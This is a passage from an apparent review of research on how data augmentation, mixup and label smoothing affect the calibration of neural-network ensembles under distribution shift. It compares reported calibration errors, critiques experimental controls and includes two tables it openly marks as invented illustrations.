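| AugMix | 1.48% | 1.41% | 4.76% | 4.69% |
| Adversarial changes | 1.34% | 1.29% | 4.49% | 4.75% |
| Stochastic depth | 1.70% | 1.45% | 9.91% | 8.50% |

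ECE fell in five of the six comparisons, but RMS calibration error fell in only three. With AugMix, RMS error rose from 3.19% to 3.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.46% to 5.60% on CIFAR-100. Whether different AugMix severities improved calibration on clean images therefore depends on the measure.

Stickland and Murray also tested whether members should see some unaltered images. For AugMix, they replaced the final blend of original and altered image with a random choice between the two, picking the original 12.5% of the time. They compared this with altering every image, using different severities in both cases:

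| Test set | ECE, all images altered | ECE, 12.5% unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.38% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.07% | 4.47% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 4.63% | 4.78% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10.7% | 9.92% |

Leaving some training images unaltered improved calibration on both clean test sets, probably because those images resembled the test data. Results on corrupted images were mixed. With adversarial changes, leaving some images unaltered also lowered ECE on clean data, from 1.56% to 1.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.92% to 4.75% on CIFAR-100.

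Combining AugMix with adversarial changes mainly helped on clean data. With training on all available images, the combination lowered ECE on the clean test sets from 1.15% to 1.00% for CIFAR-10 and from 4.95% to 4.51% for CIFAR-100. But in the earlier comparisons, with 5,000 images held out, it raised ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 9.92% to 10.8%.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Stickland and Murray give no error bars, so it is hard to tell a small gain from luck. All six ECE comparisons on corrupted data favoured different severities, which would happen only once in 64 times if each comparison were a coin toss. This suggests a real effect overall, but not necessarily for AugMix. With different AugMix severities, changing only how the original image was mixed in moved ECE between 4.30% and 4.78% on CIFAR-10-C, a range about five times the 0.09-point gain from varying the severity.

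The AugMix comparison also changed the average severity, from 3 in the control to 2.5 in the ensemble with different severities. The weaker augmentation alone might have helped or harmed calibration. A control that reshuffled severities 1 to 4 among the members would have avoided this problem.

The adversarial comparison did include such a control, in which every member trained on the full mixture of severities. Both ensembles therefore had the same average severity and saw the same range of alterations. The drops from 14.3% to 13.2% and from 19.9% to 18.9% are thus the study's best evidence that assigning severities to particular members matters, though the benefit was small compared with that of AugMix.

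It is also unclear whether diversity caused these drops, because Stickland and Murray did not measure disagreement between members. Zamyatin and colleagues later found that the members of a BatchEnsemble were nearly identical, but those members all trained on the same kind of data. Training on different severities might have made the members differ more, or it might have left them nearly identical and changed how the shared weights learned. Comparing the members' predictions on corrupted images would help distinguish these explanations.

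### Street scenes

Cygert and colleagues tested separately trained networks with different kinds of augmentation, which should allow much more diversity. Their smaller ensemble had three networks of different designs, all trained with random colour changes. The larger one added two networks trained on images redrawn in the style of paintings. For one pair of tests, they trained the networks on game scenes and tested them on real streets. For the other, they trained on German cities and tested on American roads with more varied weather and light.

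| Shift | Ensemble | Members' average ECE | Ensemble ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game to real streets | Three networks, colour changes | 7.1% | 2.45% |
| Game to real streets | Five networks, both augmentations | 6.1% | 1.10% |
| German to American roads | Three networks, colour changes | 4.9% | 1.99% |
| German to American roads | Five networks, both augmentations | 4.6% | 1.09% |

The larger ensemble was better calibrated under both shifts, but its two additional members were also better calibrated than the original three. On the real street scenes, the members' average ECE fell by 1.0 point and the ensemble's by 1.35, so better members could explain most of that improvement. On American roads, the members' average fell by only 0.3 points and the ensemble's by 0.9, so diversity or size may have contributed more there. Five networks trained only with colour changes would have been a useful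 control.

Adding the two networks raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.81% to 1.02% on clean game images and lowered it from 0.36% to 0.29% on clean German street scenes.

### Crop images

Farag and colleagues tested calibration under shift on drone photographs of cauliflower fields, where the network had to separate plants from soil. They compared snapshot ensembles trained without augmentation and ensembles trained with random flips and rotations of up to 25°. They altered the test images in four ways (brightness and contrast, added noise, rotation, and zoom), each at 20 levels, for a total of 80 conditions.

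Augmentation improved calibration for both ST-LoRA and ensembles that trained the whole network. It also improved ST-LoRA's segmentation accuracy but reduced that of the other ensembles. Farag and colleagues attribute the better calibration to greater diversity between members.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of augmentation, because the comparison ensembles were trained without augmentation. A single network might also have become better calibrated with the same flips and rotations. Rotation was used in both training and testing, so the milder test rotations were a shift the augmented members had already trained on.

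The members also probably did not have different augmentations. The paper describes the augmentation as specific to each member, but according to its appendix, no member had a fixed augmentation of its own, and diversity came from random alterations throughout training. The test is therefore better evidence for augmenting an ensemble than for assigning a separate augmentation to each member.

### Human motion

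In *EnsAug*, De, Irani and Metsis (2026) trained each network with a different kind of augmentation, using recordings of body and hand positions rather than images. For example, one network trained on recordings with a changed camera distance, another on rotated viewpoints, and another on resized hands. The ensemble had eight members for sign language and six for whole-body actions, and it chose the class with the most votes.

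On a set of 450 German signs, the average member was 89.7% accurate, an ensemble of five was 92.0% accurate, and the full ensemble of eight was 92.7% accurate. The people in the test recordings did not appear in the training data, so this was a mild natural shift. Across all the datasets, the ensemble beat both a single network trained on a random mixture of the augmentations and a bagging ensemble trained without augmentation.

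De and colleagues did not measure calibration. They combined the members' predictions by majority vote, which discards each member's confidence, so their accuracy results do not show whether averaged probabilities would be calibrated.

The controls also do not isolate the effect of diversity. Only a single network was trained on the mixture, and the bagging ensemble was trained on resampled data without augmentation. The study lacks a control ensemble in which every member trains on the mixture. Such a control would also test De and colleagues' suggestion that one network struggles to learn several alterations at once because they pull its weights in conflicting directions.

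De and colleagues measured how much members' errors overlapped. For a pair of members, they divided the number of recordings both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.37 for the German signs and 0.63 for a set of 300 American signs. If two members have equal error rates, an overlap of 0.37 means that each shares 54% of its mistakes with the other. If their errors were independent, the share would be only about 10%, the average member's error rate. An overlap of 0.63 means that each shares 77% of its mistakes.

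Members trained on different augmentations still made many mistakes on the same recordings. De and colleagues did not report this overlap for members trained on the same augmentation, so it is unknown whether using different augmentations reduced it.

The choice of augmentations seems to matter. De and colleagues also combined six networks trained with generic alterations, such as random noise or rescaling, but this ensemble was only 0 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate than its best member on the four datasets. They argue that such alterations can produce movements that a human body cannot make.

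### An experiment that would isolate diversity

A clean test would compare ensembles whose members are equally accurate and confident but differ in how varied their augmentations are. Separately trained networks make this possible. Researchers could choose four augmentations that do not resemble the test corruptions and train four networks on each. From these 16 networks, they could build two groups of four-member ensembles:

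- Four ensembles whose members all trained on the same augmentation.
- All 256 possible ensembles with one member from each augmentation.

Every network appears equally often within each group, so the members' average confidence and accuracy are the same for both. Any difference in the ensembles' average signed gap must then come from how their members' predictions combine. Here is an invented result for corrupted images:

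| Members' augmentations | Members' confidence | Members' accuracy | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Different | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 | +0.02 |

In this example, using different augmentations reduces overconfidence by 3 percentage points, because confidence falls by 2 points and accuracy rises by 1. Better individual members could not have caused either change, because both groups contain the same networks.

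To test whether giving each member a different augmentation is better than giving every member all of them, researchers could also train four more networks, each on a mixture of the four augmentations, and combine them into another ensemble. If this ensemble did as well as the ensembles with different augmentations, assigning one augmentation to each member would have no practical benefit, even if it increased diversity.

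The experiment would require 20 networks, or 100 with five repeats. Zamyatin and colleagues took 15 minutes to train one small ResNet, so training all 100 networks would take about 25 hours on similar hardware.

The researchers should report the usual measures at each corruption severity, with and without temperature scaling, and also the share of images on which all members choose the same wrong class. That share should fall if the different augmentations work as intended.

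The same design would not work for BatchEnsemble, because its members share weights and cannot be moved between ensembles. The best available control is to reshuffle the augmentations among members before each update, as Stickland and Murray did for adversarial changes, and measure whether fixed assignments make the members disagree more than reshuffled ones do.

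## When augmentation makes an ensemble underconfident

Some augmentations improve a single network's calibration but worsen an ensemble's. Mixup and label smoothing lower each member's confidence, and averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence further while raising accuracy. On clean images, the ensemble usually ends up underconfident. On corrupted images, where members tend to be overconfident, the lower confidence can improve calibration, but it can also make the ensemble underconfident.

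### Mixup in three kinds of ensemble

Wen and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with and without mixup as deep ensembles, BatchEnsembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The first two had four members, and dropout used 20 random runs. The mixup strength was α = 1, which had worked best in their search. In all three kinds of ensemble, mixup raised accuracy on clean images but made calibration worse. These are the figures for two of them:

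| Clean data | Ensemble | Accuracy without mixup | Accuracy with mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble | 96.2% | 97.0% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.7% | 97.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BatchEnsemble | 81.9% | 83.1% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 82.7% | 83.9% | 2.1% | 9.4% |

Two other calibration measures, designed to reduce the bias of ECE, ranked the methods the same way. On ImageNet, mixup had a negligible effect, raising the ECE of a BatchEnsemble from 2.0% to 2.1%.

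### How the reductions add up

On CIFAR-100, reliability diagrams showed that the single network and the BatchEnsemble were both underconfident with mixup, the BatchEnsemble more so. Neither was underconfident without it.

Later results allow an estimate of how much of the underconfidence comes from soft labels and how much from averaging. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, tested single Wide ResNets and deep ensembles of four. The signed gaps below are inferred from their accuracies and ECEs, assuming that the calibration errors in each row are mostly in one direction. All figures are in percentage points on clean data, and mixup uses α = 1.

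| Data | Training | Single network's signed gap | Fall in confidence from averaging | Gain in accuracy from averaging | Ensemble's signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | +2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | −5.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | +4.8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | −7.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered the signed gap by about 1.2 points for both ordinary and mixup networks. This removed most of the ordinary networks' overconfidence but made the mixup networks' underconfidence worse. Most of the mixup ensemble's calibration error was already present in its members. Averaging contributed more on CIFAR-100, where even the ordinary ensemble was somewhat underconfident, so there was no overconfidence for soft labels to correct.

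Adding members makes the underconfidence worse, though the effect levels off. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and ECE on clean test images rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. They also tested mixup with Monte Carlo dropout and with SWAG, which averages networks sampled around the end of one training run. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging raised ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG.

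### Label smoothing has the same effect

If soft labels cause the problem, label smoothing should cause it too, even though it leaves the images unchanged. Wen and colleagues applied increasing amounts of label smoothing to the same three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10. ECE rose in all three, especially when smoothing moved 20% or more of the probability away from the true class.

They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Soft labels represent uncertainty about an image's class, while disagreement between members represents uncertainty about which network to trust. Most benchmark images are unambiguous, so uncertainty about their class is mostly unwarranted. It can still be useful in a single network because it offsets overconfidence that the network has no other way to reduce. An ensemble already reduces overconfidence by averaging its members' predictions, so training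 them on soft labels as well may make it underconfident.

### CAMixup

To keep mixup's accuracy without the underconfidence, Wen and colleagues proposed *confidence-adjusted mixup* (CAMixup), which applies mixup only to some classes. After every pass through the training data, it measures accuracy and average confidence for each class on held-out images. The rule for the next pass is:

- If confidence on class i is equal to or above accuracy, apply mixup to its training images.
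- If confidence on class i is below accuracy, train on its images without mixup.

Suppose a network is right on 98% of cars with an average confidence of 95%, and on 90% of cats with an average confidence of 94%. CAMixup would then mix the cat images and leave the car images alone. If the network later became underconfident about cats, CAMixup would stop mixing those images too. In a BatchEnsemble trained for 250 passes on CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

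Wen and colleagues tested CAMixup alone and together with AugMix. These are the ECEs of the BatchEnsembles:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| Mixup | 6.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| CAMixup | 1.2% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| AugMix | 1.02% | 2.6% | 2.96% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and mixup | 1.71% | 2.8% | 4.19% | 4.8% |
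| AugMix and CAMixup | 0.45% | 2.4% | 2.35% | 4.4% |

CAMixup removed the harm on clean images and kept nearly all of mixup's benefit on corrupted ones. Its clean accuracy was at most 0.2 percentage points lower than mixup's. Combining CAMixup with AugMix gave the lowest ECE on three of the four test sets and nearly the lowest on clean CIFAR-100.

One limitation is that all images in a class get the same treatment, although some cats are much easier to recognise than others. Wen and colleagues also tried applying mixup to the images a network most often learns and then forgets during training. This improved most measures on CIFAR-10, but they could not reproduce the improvement on CIFAR-100.

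### Why CAMixup only partly repairs deep ensembles

Deep ensembles benefited less:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.15% | 8.0% | 9.42% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 1.92% | 4.4% | 5.22% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.59% | 3.3% | 5.13% | 6.7% |
| AugMix and mixup | 2.71% | 4.3% | 6.86% | 7.6% |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 1.89% | 4.7% | 5.29% | 5.9% |

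CAMixup was much better than mixup on clean images, but its ECE was still more than twice that of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues suggest that mixup harms deep ensembles more, which leaves more for CAMixup to correct. That is true when AugMix is also used, but with mixup alone the two kinds of ensemble had almost the same ECE.

Another possible reason is that CAMixup brings the members close to calibration. Averaging separately trained networks would then still make the ensemble underconfident, as it does with other calibrated members. If the members of a BatchEnsemble are as similar as Zamyatin and colleagues found, averaging them lowers confidence less, so calibrating the members nearly calibrates the ensemble.

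### Why lower confidence can help under shift

Members are usually overconfident on corrupted images, so lowering their confidence can correct an error instead of creating one. Whether it does depends on how much overconfidence is left after averaging. Here are two invented ensembles, each before and after soft labels lower its confidence by 0.10 at every severity:

| Signed gap at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average size |
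|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.27 | 0.120 |
| A with soft labels | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.17 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble B | 0 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.14 | 0.050 |
| B with soft labels | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0.066 |

Soft labels improve the average for A, which is very overconfident, but worsen it for B. Even A becomes underconfident at the two mildest severities.

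The deep ensembles of Wen and colleagues followed this pattern. Without AugMix, they were poorly calibrated on corrupted images, and mixup lowered their ECE from 9.8% to 8.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 13.8% to 8.9% on CIFAR-100-C. AugMix left less calibration error to correct, and adding mixup to it raised ECE from 3.3% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 6.7% to 7.6% on CIFAR-100-C. Mixup also improves accuracy on corrupted images, which reduces overconfidence and leaves less for its soft labels to correct.

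### An ensemble that stayed underconfident under noise

Rahaman and Thiery found a case in which averaging mixup networks made calibration much worse even on corrupted images. They tested the networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on images with Gaussian noise:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 59.4% | 6.57% | 1.237 | 0.549 |
| Ensemble | 64.6% | 15.13% | 1.145 | 0.511 |

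The ensemble must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of about 49.5%. An overconfident ensemble with the same ECE would have an average confidence of about 80%, but the members' average was at most 66%. Fitting a single temperature after averaging lowered the ensemble's ECE to 1.65%, so most of the error was in the overall level of confidence.

On clean images, the ensemble's accuracy was 70.7% and its inferred confidence was about 56.8%. Noise therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points and confidence by about 7. Confidence fell roughly as much as it should have, but it was already far too low on clean images. A shift reduces underconfidence only if accuracy falls more than confidence, which did not happen here.

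This test shows that distribution shift does not always cancel the underconfidence. It does not show that mixup ensembles are generally underconfident on corrupted images, because the setup was unusual, with very few training images, strong mixup and a single type of noise that reduced the members' accuracy by only 7 points.

Rahaman and Thiery also found evidence that the effect of mixup depends on how unfamiliar an image is. They measured the distance from each clean CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image, using features another network had learned without labels. At every mixup strength, the ensembles became more overconfident, or less underconfident, as this distance grew. More mixup generally lowered confidence relative to accuracy, so a strength that suits unfamiliar images may be too high for familiar ones.

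### The best mixup strength for an ensemble

Wu and Williamson varied the strength of mixup from α = 0.1 to α = 2 and found on CIFAR-10 that an ensemble needs much less mixing than a single network. Their results on corrupted data come from one run of each model.

| α | Clean ECE, single network | Clean ECE, ensemble | Corrupted ECE, single network | Corrupted ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
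| No mixup | 2.02% | 0.78% | 16.03% | 10.29% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 1.91% | 6.96% | 1.30% |
| 0.4 | 2.68% | 3.86% | 4.11% | 3.27% |
| 1 | 5.36% | 6.55% | 2.34% | 5.43% |
| 2 | 8.59% | 9.71% | 4.70% | 9.30% |

On corrupted images, a single network was best calibrated at α = 1 and an ensemble at α = 0.1. Averaging lowered ECE from 6.96% to 1.30% at α = 0.1, but raised it from 2.34% to 5.43% at α = 1. The best settings were the same on CIFAR-100-C. Anyone who chooses the augmentation strength for a single network and then builds an ensemble may therefore lose much of the benefit. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the best weight decay can also differ between a single network and an ensemble.

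Even the weakest mixup raised the ensemble's ECE on clean images, from 0.78% to 1.91% for CIFAR-10 and from 3.1% to 7.4% for CIFAR-100. No single mixup strength was best for both clean and corrupted images.

Wu and Williamson therefore proposed *MixupMP*, which trains every member on both mixed and unmixed images. The unmixed images keep confidence high near the training data, and the mixed ones lower it further away. A number r sets the weight of the mixed images in the loss. At r = 0 the method is an ordinary deep ensemble, and as r grows it approaches an ensemble trained only with mixup. With equal weights (r = 1) and α = 2, the results were:

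| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78% | 10.29% | 3.14% | 7.65% |
| Mixup only | 9.71% | 9.30% | 13.30% | 9.37% |
| Mixed and unmixed images | 1.67% | 1.03% | 5.49% | 2.43% |

This version was also the most accurate of the three on all four test sets. Its clean ECE was still higher than the ordinary ensemble's, though lowering the weight r to 0.1 reduced it to 0.46% on CIFAR-10 and 3.95% on CIFAR-100. Each training step used equal numbers of mixed and unmixed images, twice as many in total as a step of ordinary training, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

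### A less favourable test of CAMixup

Wu and Williamson also tested CAMixup, using Monte Carlo dropout instead of separate networks. At α = 1, the strength that Wen and colleagues used, the ECEs were:

| Dropout ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.46% | 8.72% | 3.69% | 15.68% |
| Mixup | 6.71% | 2.98% | 8.98% | 2.33% |
| CAMixup | 1.63% | 7.11% | 2.05% | 11.96% |

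CAMixup again fixed calibration on clean images, but it lost most of mixup's benefit on corrupted ones. Wu and Williamson attribute this loss to CAMixup's use of clean held-out images. When the network is underconfident on clean images of a class, CAMixup switches mixup off for that class, even if the lower confidence would be appropriate for noisy images.

Wen and colleagues, who also tested dropout ensembles, had found CAMixup about as well calibrated as mixup on corrupted images. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, so CAMixup is a well-supported correction for clean data, but its calibration under shift needs to be checked separately.

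### Other later tests of soft labels

Natural shifts show the same trade-off between clean and shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks for their eight tasks. Without recalibration, ensembles whose members were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had a lower ECE and Brier score under shift than ensembles with ordinary training on all eight tasks. On clean data, however, their ECE was often higher, and Roschewitz and colleagues give five tasks as examples. The label smoothing was mild, so these results do not support using strong soft labels.

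*Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) confirms that strong mixup can make even a single network underconfident. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports a mixup network with an accuracy of 95.6% and an ECE of 14.0% on clean CIFAR-10. The network must have been underconfident, because at that accuracy its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. Its ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 12.4%, so corruption hardly reduced the calibration error. Training the network to withstand small worst-case changes in the data lowered the ECE to 7.5% on clean images and 7.3% on corrupted ones. The comparison used single networks, so the effect on an ensemble is unknown.

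### Choosing augmentations for individual members

When ensemble members train on different augmentations, the ensemble's confidence depends partly on whether those augmentations keep the labels or soften them. AugMix keeps the labels, and it improved the calibration of both BatchEnsembles and deep ensembles on corrupted images. In Wen and colleagues' reliability diagrams, AugMix alone did not make BatchEnsembles underconfident on clean images, but adding mixup did. Stickland and Murray used AugMix and adversarial changes, so they avoided the loss of confidence that soft labels directly cause.

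Augmentations that keep the label can also make an ensemble underconfident. On clean CIFAR-100, AugMix raised the ECE of deep ensembles almost as much as CAMixup did. One explanation is that AugMix left the members with too little overconfidence to offset the drop in confidence from averaging. Any training method that calibrates the members can have this result, whether or not it changes the labels. Whether a method changes the labels is still a useful first guide, because methods that keep them usually leave members somewhat overconfident. The better test is the ensemble's signed calibration gap, meaning its average confidence minus its accuracy.

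Using soft labels for only some members would weaken the labels' effect on the ensemble's confidence. Suppose four members choose the same class, three at a confidence of 0.96 and one, trained with mixup, at 0.88. The ensemble's confidence is then 0.94, only 0.02 lower than without mixup. If all four were trained with mixup, it would be 0.88.

The hyperparameter ensembles of Wenzel and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their members could have different amounts of label smoothing. The ensembles' calibration results on clean data were mixed. Wenzel and colleagues chose the members by the ensemble's loss on held-out images, which penalises underconfident combinations. The same method could select members with different mixup strengths, although selecting on clean images would again favour less softening than corrupted images may need.
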